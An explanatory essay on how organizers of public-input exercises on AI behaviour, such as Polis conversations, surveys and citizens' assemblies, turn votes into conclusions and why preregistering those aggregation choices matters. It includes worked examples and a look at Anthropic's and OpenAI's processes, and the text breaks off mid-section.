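# Preregistering how public input on AI behaviour is turned into conclusions

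## From public votes to "what the public wants": the choices in between

Public input on AI behaviour is the practice of asking a large group of people how AI systems should act, then turning their answers into rules for a model or advice for a government. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have tried it with panels of about a thousand people, and governments and universities have tried it with online voting tools and small assemblies of citizens. In every case, the organizer (whoever runs the process and controls its settings) has to decide what to count, how to count it and what to call the result to get from raw answers to "the public wants this". Each decision that turns individual answers into a collective result is an aggregation choice. Preregistration, a practice borrowed from the sciences, means publicly recording those choices before anyone has seen the answers.

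One reason to ask the public is that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and the public has little opportunity to weigh in, as Anthropic concedes in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo on one experiment in public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and adds that a model's defaults are powerful even where users can personalize it. Another reason is that the people whom a technology harms are well placed to recognize the harm, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in the research paper behind Anthropic's memo, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*.

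Governments seek public input largely for legitimacy. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, describes a public that wants action on AI but trusts neither the federal government nor technology executives to take it. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, goes further, proposing that 100 randomly chosen Americans select three sets of principles for AI models and that developers be required to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The method used to compute such results becomes more important as more decisions depend on them.

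### Three ways of asking

Polis is an open-source tool for online voting. Participants see short statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on, and an algorithm groups participants who voted alike and identifies statements on which the groups agree (The Computational Democracy Project, *Polis*). *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements per conversation, and lists governments in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Taiwan among the tool's users.

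In a survey, the organizer writes the questions and respondents answer them separately. OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people in 19 countries, showing each person between five and twenty prompts and asking them to rank four possible model responses to each prompt.

A citizens' assembly is much smaller and slower. The organizer draws members of the public by lot so that the group resembles the wider population, and the members hear experts, discuss and make recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss example that combined two of the three forms. The organizers surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, then brought together 40 of them for four days, who wrote 20 proposals.

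### From raw answer to conclusion

The steps from answer to conclusion are much the same in all three, although the members of an assembly take some of those steps themselves.

1. The organizer admits statements. On Polis this means writing seed statements, which are in place before the first participant arrives, and accepting or rejecting what participants submit. In a survey it means choosing the questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it had selected shaped the feedback it received.
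2. The organizer collects votes. This includes deciding which answers to offer (is there an "unsure" button?) and who sees which statement.
3. The organizer groups people, or decides not to. Gelauff recomputed the number of opinion groups from the final votes of 112 Polis conversations and got a different number from the published one in 42 of them. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better, only that they differ.
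4. The organizer scores agreement. The simplest score is the share of people who agree. Polis also computes group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement rates of the groups, so that one dissenting group can sink a popular statement.
5. The organizer applies a threshold, above which a statement counts as agreed.
6. The organizer merges and rewords. Similar statements become one, and a wish becomes an instruction that a model can follow. Usually nobody has voted on the final wording.
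7. The organizer declares conclusions, which means choosing the results that go into the summary and the words that describe them.
8. The developer or authority adopts the result or declines it. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of its survey, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

With only two defensible options at each step, there are 256 routes from the same answers to a conclusion. Many of them will lead to the same conclusion, but the steps also affect each other. In a transcript on SayIt, a speaker describing the use of Polis in Taiwan explains a threshold that depends on how participants are grouped. A statement must win the equivalent of the whole larger group and half of the smaller one. That is 80% of people if the groups split six to four, and 90% if they split eight to two. With the same votes, a statement with 85% agreement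 would therefore pass under the first split and fail under the second.

### One statement, two verdicts

Suppose 100 people vote on the statement "The AI should not give its own opinion on political questions". Sixty agree, 15 disagree and 25 pass. The organizer counts a statement as agreed if it gets at least 70% agreement.

If passes count as votes, agreement is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and the statement fails. If the organizer leaves them out, agreement is 60 out of 75, or 80%, and the statement succeeds.

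There are arguments for both rules. A person who passed did not agree, and an organizer who writes "70% of participants want this" is making a claim about participants, including that person. But the button on Polis is labelled "Pass / Unsure", so a pass may come from someone who has no view, has never thought about the matter, or could not understand the wording. It seems odd to let such people block a statement just as opponents do, and elections generally leave abstainers out of the percentages. An organizer could also reject both verdicts and list the statement as unresolved, because a quarter of voters took no side. Polis itself counts passes. The formula for a group's agreement rate in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) divides by all votes on the statement, so every pass lowers the rate.

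If the threshold is *t* and a share *p* of voters pass, the two rules give different results whenever agreement among all voters is at least *t*(1 − *p*) but below *t*. With a threshold of 70% and 25% passes, this affects every statement with agreement of at least 52.5% but below 70%. With 10% passes, the lower limit rises to 63%. Both pass rates are realistic, at least for individuals. In Gelauff's data, the median participant passed on 9.5% of votes, and a quarter passed on about 24.5% or more.

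When the Swiss survey asked whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates in Switzerland, 50% of respondents said no, 14% said yes and 33% were uncertain. EPFL AI Center summed this up as half of respondents doubting it. Among those who took a side, about 78% said no, so a summary could have said nearly four in five with equal accuracy. The same publication reports data protection as the top political priority for 68% in its summary, but as 36.4% of responses in its body. Respondents could pick up to two priorities, so both figures can be right, the first as a share of people and the second as a share of answers. A reader who sees only one of them will get a rather different picture of how dominant the concern is.

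Some results are the same whichever rule applies. In the same survey, 90% agreed that AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and 2% disagreed. No reasonable way of treating the undecided would change that result. The choice of rule matters for results in the middle of the range, where contested questions tend to fall.

### Forking paths

An organizer who picks the pass rule after seeing the votes can bias the result without any wish to deceive. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) gave this problem its name in statistics, and it distinguishes several ways of arriving at a test result. In a preregistered analysis, the researcher fixes all the analysis choices φ (which cases to exclude, how to code the answers, which comparison to make) before computing the result *T*(*y*; φ) from the data *y*. In "fishing", the researcher runs many analyses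 and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken worry about a case between these two, in which the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. The choices then depend on the data, and the result is *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)).

Their example is a short mathematics test that Democrats and Republicans take in two versions, one about health care and one about the military. The researcher expects the context to matter. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher does one test, finds support for the theory, and can truthfully deny having searched for it.

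Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, objected in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that this looks like ordinary multiple testing, where a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. Gelman and Loken argue that the problem can arise even if the researcher never ran the other regressions. Gelman writes in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that it is not enough to know how many analyses a researcher performed; one also has to know which analyses the researcher would have performed on different data. The forks begin with decisions about exclusions and coding, well before any statistical test.

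Gelman and Loken's argument also applies to public input, with one adjustment. They write about p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if chance alone were at work. A list of agreed statements often has no p-value, so there may be no error rate to correct, but the rule for counting votes can still depend on the answers. In the earlier example, 60 people agreed with a statement, 15 disagreed and 25 passed. If the statement describes what the model already does, the organizer may decide that people who passed have no opinion, and leave them out. If it demands a costly change, the same organizer may decide that 40 people in 100 declined to support it, and count those who passed. Each decision is sensible by itself. But if ten statements of each kind all received these votes, an organizer who reasoned this way every time would report that the public endorsed all ten descriptions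 of current behaviour and none of the ten demands for change.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own choices about aggregation method, merging and rewording "introduce researcher degrees of freedom", the usual term for this kind of latitude.

### The developer's stake

A developer that asks the public about its own model has a stake in the answer, because disagreement may mean rewriting the model's principles, retraining and retesting it, and perhaps giving up a nearly finished feature. OpenAI says its internal review weighed the crowd's preferences alongside product and behaviour changes "already in flight".

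AI companies also have reputations to protect. Mint's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% the previous October. In that climate, a finding that the public agrees with a company is very useful to it. Austin (2026) argues in the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that both financial and political incentives push everyone involved towards faster development.

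OpenAI announced that people "largely agree" with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It based this on about 80% agreement between participants' rankings of responses and those of one of its own models, which applied the Spec to the same responses. OpenAI warned that the choice of model affects the interpretation, reported where the public disagreed and released the data, which suggests it was not trying to hide an awkward result. Still, an outsider cannot tell from the published figure whether OpenAI would have chosen the same measure and headline if the first numbers had been less favourable. Other organizers with a stake in the result, such as a ministry with a bill to pass or a campaign group opposed to AI, could use the same choices to push the conclusion in the opposite direction.

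### Fixing the choices in advance

Preregistration is a dated public record of the analysis plan, which the organizer files before seeing the results and cannot alter afterwards. In the voting example, it would include a rule for how to treat passes. In a registered report, outside experts also review the plan and a journal accepts the study for publication, both before the results exist. In an independent analysis, people whom the organizer does not control analyse the same raw data.

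Gelauff recommends that organizers decide the policy for admitting statements deliberately, preferably in advance, and document it. For grouping participants, however, Gelauff recommends waiting until voting has closed and then making more conscious choices on the complete data. There are good technical grounds for running the final grouping on all the votes, but if the organizer also picks the method at that point, the votes can influence which method is chosen. The organizer can avoid this by writing the method down beforehand and running it once voting has closed.

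### What lies outside the analysis plan

Two other sources of error are often raised in the same discussions, and preregistering an analysis plan fixes neither. The first is who takes part. The Swiss organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and about one in ten answered. Those willing to spend four days on the assembly were more likely than respondents overall to have a tertiary education (49.2% against 44.0%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (6.8% against 11.2%). The organizers partly corrected for this when they drew the final 40. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English.

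The other is what people have heard before they answer. Members of the Swiss assembly listened to experts, including a professor from the centre that organized it, before they wrote their proposals. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. The change may have come from what they learned, the choice of speakers, or the pleasant experience of spending four days together. A rule for counting votes can't separate these explanations. An organizer can follow a preregistered plan exactly and still end up with an accurate report of what an unrepresentative or one-sidedly briefed group thinks. Even a perfect, fairly briefed sample doesn't prevent an organizer from choosing the pass rule after seeing the votes.

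## How Polis filters statements, forms groups and scores consensus

Researchers can study Polis's aggregation choices in detail because its code is open and many organizers publish the raw votes. Small and colleagues, several of whom work for the organizations behind the tool, described the method in 2021. To see what it does in practice, Gelauff then searched the web for published Polis data, found usable records of 271 conversations and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear beginning and end. These 119 conversations contain about 6.5 million votes but are not a random sample (one Slovak organization ran 22 of them), and Gelauff had to infer some of the organizers' decisions from the votes.

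### Seed statements

Seeds give the first participants something to vote on. In Gelauff's data, the median organizer wrote 23 seeds before voting began. The middle half wrote between 16 and 32, and one wrote 142. Seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end of the median conversation, and 77% in one conversation.

Organizers generally don't seem to fill conversations with statements everyone already accepts. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on opening seed statements, compared with 17.0% of their votes on each other's statements. Little can be inferred from this average about any particular organizer, and the way Polis picks statements to show may explain some of the gap.

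Seeds also affect the grouping. Polis groups people by how they voted on all the statements, so ten seeds about political neutrality and one about privacy will tend to divide participants by their views on neutrality. An organizer could avoid this by writing no seeds, but then the first few participants would set the agenda. Asking outsiders with opposing views to write equal numbers of seeds takes more work but makes it harder for the organizer to bias the list.

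In 61% of the conversations, the organizer added more statements after voting had begun, typically nine. An innocent reason to do so is to correct a statement. Polis does not let organizers edit statements, so they have to reject the original and submit a new version, which starts with no votes. Gelauff found that 9.8% of these late additions closely resembled a participant's earlier statement, while only 0.2% resembled a later one. This pattern would be expected if organizers were rewording participants' statements, though the data can't confirm any single case.

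### Moderation

Under strict moderation, a participant's statement appears only after the organizer accepts it. Under permissive moderation, the statement appears at once and the organizer can remove it later. Gelauff could establish the setting for 115 conversations, of which 59 used strict moderation.

Strict moderation keeps out abuse, private information and duplicates, but it also lets the organizer reject a statement before anyone has voted on it. Accepted statements may still appear too late for early voters to see them. Permissive moderation lets participants judge most statements for themselves, but spreads their votes over a longer list. In either case, Polis doesn't tell people whether the organizer accepted their statement.

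Participants in 112 conversations submitted about 37,000 statements, and organizers rejected 45% of them. But a few very large conversations account for much of that total. Counting each conversation equally, the median rejection rate is 14.0% where participants could vote on nearly all the available statements, and 30.1% where there were too many for that. An organizer or a critic could quote any of these figures as the usual rejection rate.

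Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because more people had passed. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which is within the margin of error. This looks more like organizers removing unclear or irrelevant statements than unpopular ones. However, under strict moderation organizers can reject a statement before anyone votes on it, and the comparison can't measure what participants would have thought of those statements.

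Polis excludes votes on rejected statements when it forms groups, but keeps them in the downloadable data. An outside analyst who doesn't remove them will be working with a different set of votes from the one Polis used to form the groups.

### Which statements people see

Participants can't choose which statement to vote on next. Polis draws one at random, with weights that depend on the votes so far. For a statement with *N* votes, of which *A* are agreements and *P* are passes, the weight is

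priority = [ *a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*N*/5)) ]²

where *a* = (*A* + 1)/(*N* + 2) and *p* = (*P* + 1)/(*N* + 2). The first factor favours statements that people agree with and the second those that few people pass on. *E* is larger for statements that separate people on the opinion map, which helps Polis to place new arrivals. The last factor is 9 for a statement without votes and falls towards 1 as votes come in, giving new statements a chance.

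The formula gives much more weight to statements that people agree with than to those they disagree with. Suppose two statements have ten votes each, all agreements for one and all disagreements for the other. Their values of *a* are 11/12 and 1/12. Because the formula squares *a*, the first statement has 121 times the weight of the second if everything else is equal. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. A statement that the first few voters dislike or don't understand may therefore be shown to hardly anyone else, even if later participants would have supported it.

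Participants have limited patience, so a tool for finding common ground has some reason to show them promising statements more often. Polis began doing this in January 2018, having previously given every statement the same weight, but a bug brought equal weights back from March 2025 to July 2026. During those roughly sixteen months, an organizer who copied the published formula into a report would have described a procedure that Polis wasn't using. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with others to measure how much the routing matters.

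The simplest alternative is to give every statement an equal chance of being shown. Each statement then gets a similar number of votes, and outsiders can check the process more easily, but participants spend more time on duplicates and hopeless proposals. Agora, a platform inspired by Polis, lets participants choose their own statements. LiquidFeedback, another deliberation platform, shows everyone the same ranked list (Grossi, 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*). A shared list is transparent, but the statements at the top will get most of the attention.

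An organizer can also make routing almost irrelevant by keeping the list of statements short. Gelauff identified 48 conversations in which people tended to vote on nearly every available statement, and 64 with more open-ended lists. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the first group and 15% in the second. People with short lists also cast slightly more votes, 33 against 27, but conversations were not randomly assigned to the two types, so the length of the list may not be the cause. With a short list, participants lose the chance to raise things the organizer hadn't thought of.

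### The votes that nobody cast

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement is 1, a disagreement −1 and a pass 0. (Gelauff warns that the signs are the other way round in the tool's own database. An analyst who takes the data from there and doesn't notice will reverse every result.)

Polis leaves people who cast fewer than seven votes out of the grouping unless they voted on every statement available to them at the time. Small and colleagues concede that this minimum is somewhat arbitrary. It matters quite a lot, because a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session and very few came back for a second. A lower minimum would include more people but place them on the map based on few votes.

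Polis also assumes that people agree with the statements they submit, without asking them to vote on them. Gelauff used submitters' other votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the cases with enough data. The method is too rough to treat this as an error rate, but some people may well submit a view just to see how others react. Letting people vote on their own statements would make the assumption unnecessary.

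The larger gap comes from statements that a participant never saw. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that others cast on the statement. If 80 people agreed and 20 disagreed, everyone who didn't vote gets 0.6. When a typical participant votes on 15% of the statements, most of their row is averages of other people's votes.

Grossi calls this crude and also objects on democratic grounds that it attributes views to people who never expressed them. The consensus scores count only real votes, but the invented votes help determine who ends up in which group.

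Remesh, a commercial platform for the same kind of exercise, predicts missing votes with more sophisticated methods. Better predictions should give better groups, but they also attribute more specific opinions to individuals, so Grossi's objection seems to apply at least as strongly. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the cells empty and estimates only the totals that a score requires. The organizer can also return to the short list, which leaves few votes missing.

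### From many statements to two dimensions

In a conversation with 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's data, each participant has a position in a space with 128 dimensions. Polis reduces this to a flat map using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the plane with the smallest sum of squared distances to the participants. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* notes that the map's axes do not stand for any particular statement. Any name for an axis, such as "trust in companies", is an interpretation.

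People with few votes land near the centre, because their rows are mostly averages. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 32 out of 128 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues chose the square root after tests in which the plain ratio pushed people out too far. They also reported a bug that counted rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them. In a heavily moderated conversation, the bug almost cancelled the correction, so moderation could unintentionally shift people on the map.

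Grossi notes that PCA was not made for yes-or-no data, which is mostly what Polis collects. Squared distances suit measurements like height, but it is less clear that a disagreement is exactly twice as far from an agreement as a pass is. The method may also be unfair, because it minimizes the total loss of information regardless of who bears it. If a small minority differs from everyone else on only a few statements, the flat map may not show that difference. Grossi wants methods that guarantee everyone fair representation on the map, but presents this as an open research problem.

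PCA is fast, well understood and easy to update as votes arrive, and it produces a picture that participants can look at. An analyst who doesn't need the picture could form groups directly from the full table. This discards nothing, but the extra dimensions may add little information when most cells contain averages.

### Dividing people into groups

Polis forms groups with *k*-means. This algorithm places *k* centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the result barely changes. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data needed to update the map, then combines them into two to five groups.

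To choose among these numbers, Polis computes a silhouette coefficient for each, which is high when people are close to members of their own group and far from everyone else. Polis repeats the calculation throughout the conversation, starting each run from the previous result. It adopts the number with the highest coefficient only after that number has scored highest four times in a row.

These precautions make sense for a live display. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the groups are meant to show participants where they stand and what people who think differently believe. That would be harder to see on a map that jumped from two groups to four and back. This reason no longer applies once voting has closed, but the published report still keeps the grouping that the last update happened to produce.

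Gelauff recalculated the number of groups for 112 conversations, keeping Polis's rules for choosing that number but leaving out the earlier steps. The recalculated number matched the published one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. About three quarters of the published results had two groups, compared with 62.5% of the recalculated ones. Gelauff did not try to establish which number fits better, since that would take a closer study of each conversation.

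Gelauff also could not recover the published groups from the exported data, which holds only the final state and not the sequence of updates that led there. Random starting points don't explain the failure, since six runs with different ones gave identical results in 97.8% of cases. An outsider can therefore repeat a fresh calculation on the final votes, but usually can't check the grouping that the organizer reported. This is a strong argument for using a fresh calculation in the final report.

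The range of two to five groups is also a choice. The algorithm must form at least two groups, so it will divide even a crowd that broadly agrees. More than five groups would be hard to describe in a short report, but a public may well contain six groups with distinct opinions.

*K*-means minimizes the total squared distance between people and their group's centre, so some people may end up in a group whose typical views are far from theirs. Grossi points to "fair clustering" algorithms that use other objectives to protect such people. On Remesh, the organizer instead usually names the groups beforehand, for example Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. This has the advantage that nobody can adjust the groups after seeing the votes. But the organizer has to know in advance which division matters, and on a question like whether an AI model should give medical advice, age or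 nationality may have little to do with how people's views differ.

Most readers of a Polis report learn about a group from the statements Polis selects to describe it. For each statement, the software compares the rate of agreement inside the group with the rate outside, taking into account the number of votes. It looks first for statements the group distinctively agrees with, and uses distinctive disagreements only if it finds none. A group that mainly shares an objection can therefore be described by other statements its members agree with.

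### Stable clusters in Austin

An analyst may have chosen a grouping after seeing the data, even if repeating the calculation produces the same groups. Gelauff and Goel (2024) describe such a choice unusually openly in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*. Their data came from an online exercise, not run on Polis, in which residents of Austin, Texas, proposed changes to the city budget. The exercise was under way when police killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. Most of the 37,006 responses arrived afterwards, and 91.5% of all responses supported some cut to police funding.

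Gelauff and Goel grouped the responses with *k*-means to find differences behind that figure. They tried two, three and four clusters and kept three, which gave "the sharpest insights and picture". One cluster was the least willing to cut police funding. The other two wanted cuts, but one opposed higher service fees while the other supported higher fees and a higher property tax. When Gelauff and Goel resampled and reclustered the responses, a response received the same label 98.6% of the time on average.

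The 98.6% means that, given three clusters, slightly different data would produce much the same ones. It doesn't establish that three was the right number, since it would be just as high if the authors had chosen three because they preferred the resulting story. They also had statistical reasons. Two clusters gave less precise estimates for 2020, four were less clearly separated, and the appendix shows both alternatives. Comparing alternatives this way is reasonable when exploring a dataset. On Polis, though, the number of groups helps determine which statements count as agreed, so an organizer who tries several numbers before choosing one can also see which statements would count under each.

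### Multiplying the groups' agreement

Once it has groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement. If *N*(*g*, *c*) members of group *g* voted on statement *c*, and *A*(*g*, *c*) of them agreed, the estimate is

*P*(*g*, *c*) = (*A*(*g*, *c*) + 1) / (*N*(*g*, *c*) + 2)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

GAC(*c*) = *P*(1, *c*) × *P*(2, *c*) × … × *P*(*k*, *c*)

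The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, which prevents division by zero and stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme value. Ten agreements out of ten votes give 0.917 rather than 1, and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.990. A group that hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.5, which halves the score. A statement can therefore fail to reach consensus because the routing rarely showed it to one of the groups. An organizer could instead require a minimum number of votes from every group and list statements with too few votes as undecided.

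An organizer could also count each pass as half a disagreement, instead of counting it fully, as Polis does, or leaving it out. In the earlier example with 60 agreements, 15 disagreements and 25 passes, agreement would then be 68.6%, just below a 70% threshold.

Multiplying is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the underlying assumption the bridging hypothesis, which holds that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. They don't think any formula can discover a collective will that exists independently of the procedure. At best, a formula offers a reasonable representation, which people should be free to question. On that view, both the decision to look for bridging statements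 and the choice of formula need justification.

### The same statement with two, three, four and five groups

If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, its score, ignoring smoothing, is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of groups. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment used a cut-off of 0.723, and the last column shows the share of every group that would have to agree for a statement to reach it.

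| Number of groups | Score at 90% agreement in each group | Agreement needed in each group for 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

The statement passes with two or three groups and fails with four or five. Nobody has changed their mind between these cases, and agreement stays at 90% both overall and within each group.

With three groups, smoothing can also reverse the result. If 27 of 30 voters in each group agree, the smoothed estimate is 28/32, or 0.875, and the score drops to 0.67. To pass with exactly 90% agreement in each group, the statement would need over 320 votes from each, while the median conversation in Gelauff's data had 332 participants in total. With two groups, about 15 votes from each would be enough.

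The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups. In Gelauff's recalculation, the number of groups rose in 33 of 112 conversations, which suggests how often this might matter. More groups would make any fixed cut-off harder to reach for a statement with even support, but the actual score could rise or fall because the new groups also have different members and rates of agreement.

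One remedy is to fix the number of groups before voting begins, though a different number may turn out to fit better. Another is to take the *k*th root of the score, where *k* is the number of groups. A statement with 90% agreement in every group then scores 0.9 however many groups there are, and an ordinary reader can understand that score. The organizer could also drop the cut-off and report the ten highest-scoring statements, but the list would have ten entries whether the public agreed on three things or thirty.

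### Two statements, two winners

The second example keeps the groups fixed, with 60% of the voters in the larger group and 40% in the smaller. Statement S has the agreement of 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller. For statement T, the figures are 99% and 70%.

| Rule | S | T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share | 86.0% | 87.4% | T |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.720 | 0.693 | S |
| Weakest group's agreement | 80% | 70% | S |
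| Product weighted by group size | 0.859 | 0.862 | T |

T has the higher overall share, at 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.874. Ranking by overall share gives every person the same weight and needs no groups, so the organizer has much less to adjust. However, it lets a majority carry a statement over the objections of nearly everyone else. GAC ranks S higher because 30% of the smaller group does not agree with T. The case for S is stronger if the smaller group is a lasting minority that would otherwise lose on every question, and weaker if an algorithm just happened to place its members together.

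The last row shows a score from a family that Blair and colleagues study. It multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, as GAC does, but first raises each to the power of that group's share of the voters, so S scores 0.9^0.6 × 0.8^0.4. The difference is tiny, but it puts T ahead again. GAC ignores group size, so a group with 5% of the voters affects the product as much as one with 95%.

Ignoring group size has a consequence that few people would guess from the name "group-aware consensus". Blair and colleagues illustrate it with 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30. Suppose 60 voters support a statement. If 60% of each group supports it, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If instead 30 supporters come from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the product rises to 0.43. GAC therefore scores a statement that most of the larger group did not support higher than one with a 60% majority in both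 groups. This happens because, for a given number of supporters, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each group, as far as group sizes allow.

Remesh scores a statement by the agreement rate of the group that agrees least. For a given average, this score is highest when every group agrees at the same rate. It is easier to explain than the product ("at least 80% of every group agreed") and does not fall just because more groups agree at the same rate. But it ignores how much the other groups agree, so a statement with 70% agreement in one group and 99% in the other gets the same score as one with 70% in both.

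The two rules rank statements differently in a small Polis conversation about AI. In March 2026, 62 people voted on 20 statements about AI in care, government and public life, and *Polis Deliberation Mirror* publishes the percentages for three groups. In every group, 86% agreed that someone should be held responsible if an AI system treats people unfairly because of race, age or disability. That statement ranks third by support in its weakest group, but eighth when the published percentages are multiplied without smoothing. Statements with full agreement in one or two groups overtake it despite having less support in their weakest group.

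In the same data, a few people could strongly affect the scores, because the smallest group had only seven members. Another 17 participants belonged to no group, so their votes affected neither score. Four of them had voted on all 20 statements, while six people who had voted only once were placed in groups. Polis makes exceptions to its seven-vote rule in very small conversations, which might explain why those six were included, but not why the four were left out.

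In the same conversation, one participant, labelled as the author of the statements, passed on all of them and belonged to the second-largest group. The top-ranked statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, received 29 agreements, one disagreement and one pass, which must have been the author's. That pass alone lowered the group's agreement from 100% to 88%, the lowest of the three groups. In a conversation this small, an organizer should decide beforehand whether their own votes count.

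### Scores that need no fixed groups

Blair and colleagues argue that any single division of the public will miss some important disagreements, so they propose using many. To score statement *x*, they split the participants into those who approve of another statement *y* and those who don't, then calculate a score from the approval of *x* in both groups. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results. For example, if half of *y*'s supporters and three quarters of everyone else approve of *x*, the weakest-group score for that split is 0.5 and the product is 0.375.

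One version, which they call pairwise disagreement, has a simpler interpretation. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the share of statements on which participants *i* and *j* voted differently. The score of *x* is then

*B*(*x*) = (1/*n*²) × the sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of participants who approve of *x*

where *n* is the number of participants and the sum counts each pair in both orders. A statement scores well if many people approve of it and those people disagree about a lot of other things. This is close to the ordinary meaning of common ground, and the calculation involves no map, no *k*-means and no number of groups. Blair and colleagues tested their scores on approval votes from two French presidential elections and on a Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, and report that they are much more robust to missing votes than Polis's method.

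That would remove several of the choices an organizer could adjust after the fact. But every statement counts equally in the average, so five versions of the same complaint count five times. An organizer who controls the seed statements and moderation would therefore still have considerable influence over the scores. Someone also has to choose between pairwise disagreement and the weighted averages that Blair and colleagues develop alongside it. The two approaches rest on different ideas of what an even spread of support is.

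All these methods score statements one at a time. Grossi describes research on choosing a whole list of statements that together represent the participants. Suppose 80 people support one set of statements, 20 support an entirely different set, and the list has room for five. A proportional method would pick four from the larger camp's set and one from the smaller's. A method designed for diversity would ensure that as many people as possible support at least one statement on the list, but might not keep the list proportional beyond that. If the two camps were the opinion groups, GAC would give all the statements a score near zero, and none would count as consensus. An organizer who wants rules that everyone can live with has reason to prefer that result, but the list would be more useful for reporting the range of public opinion.

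Some experimental evidence suggests that participants notice the difference. In a randomized controlled trial with a nationally representative sample, Venkat (2024) compared a Polis summary with summaries from a social-choice method, which draws on the mathematical theory of voting, and from an algorithm that analyses arguments. According to Gelauff, people felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one, but his brief account of the trial gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. A summary can also make readers feel represented without fully representing them, by leaving out what divides them. Even so, the result gives organizers a reason not to treat the Polis summary as the default.

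## What two AI developers decided between the answers and the conclusions

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a preregistered plan in its accounts of asking the public about AI behaviour. But both published enough detail for outsiders to examine their decisions and look for signs of when they made each one.

Anthropic ran its process, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into technology. The models involved are long out of date, but an organizer today would face much the same decisions. OpenAI published its Model Spec survey in August 2025 and a further analysis of the data in January 2026.

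### A constitution from 1,002 people

In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model chooses which of two possible responses is more consistent with a principle from a written list, called the constitution. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its model Claude. To see what would change if the public wrote it, the company trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

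The participants were 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography. They voted on a version of Polis changed only to require 30 votes from each person before they could add a statement. Huang and colleagues report that this reduced duplicates and nonsense. It may also have made the statements more alike, since most people who wrote one had already read 30 others.

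Until just before the launch, the team debated using All Our Ideas, a tool that asks people to choose between two statements at a time. The tool would have produced a ranking without opinion groups, so a statement that most people loved and a minority rejected could have ranked first. The team chose Polis before anyone voted, so the votes can't have influenced this choice.

It is less clear when the team decided whose votes to count. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, but those totals give an average of 38. An average of 34 would fit about 1,125 people, so the total may include votes from participants whom the team later removed as invalid. Neither the paper nor the earlier blog post defines "invalid". The team did publish its code and its data from before and after the removals, so outsiders can at least see whom it removed.

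### What the moderators removed

CIP moderated the statements using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. Anthropic, which had the largest stake, took no part in individual decisions.

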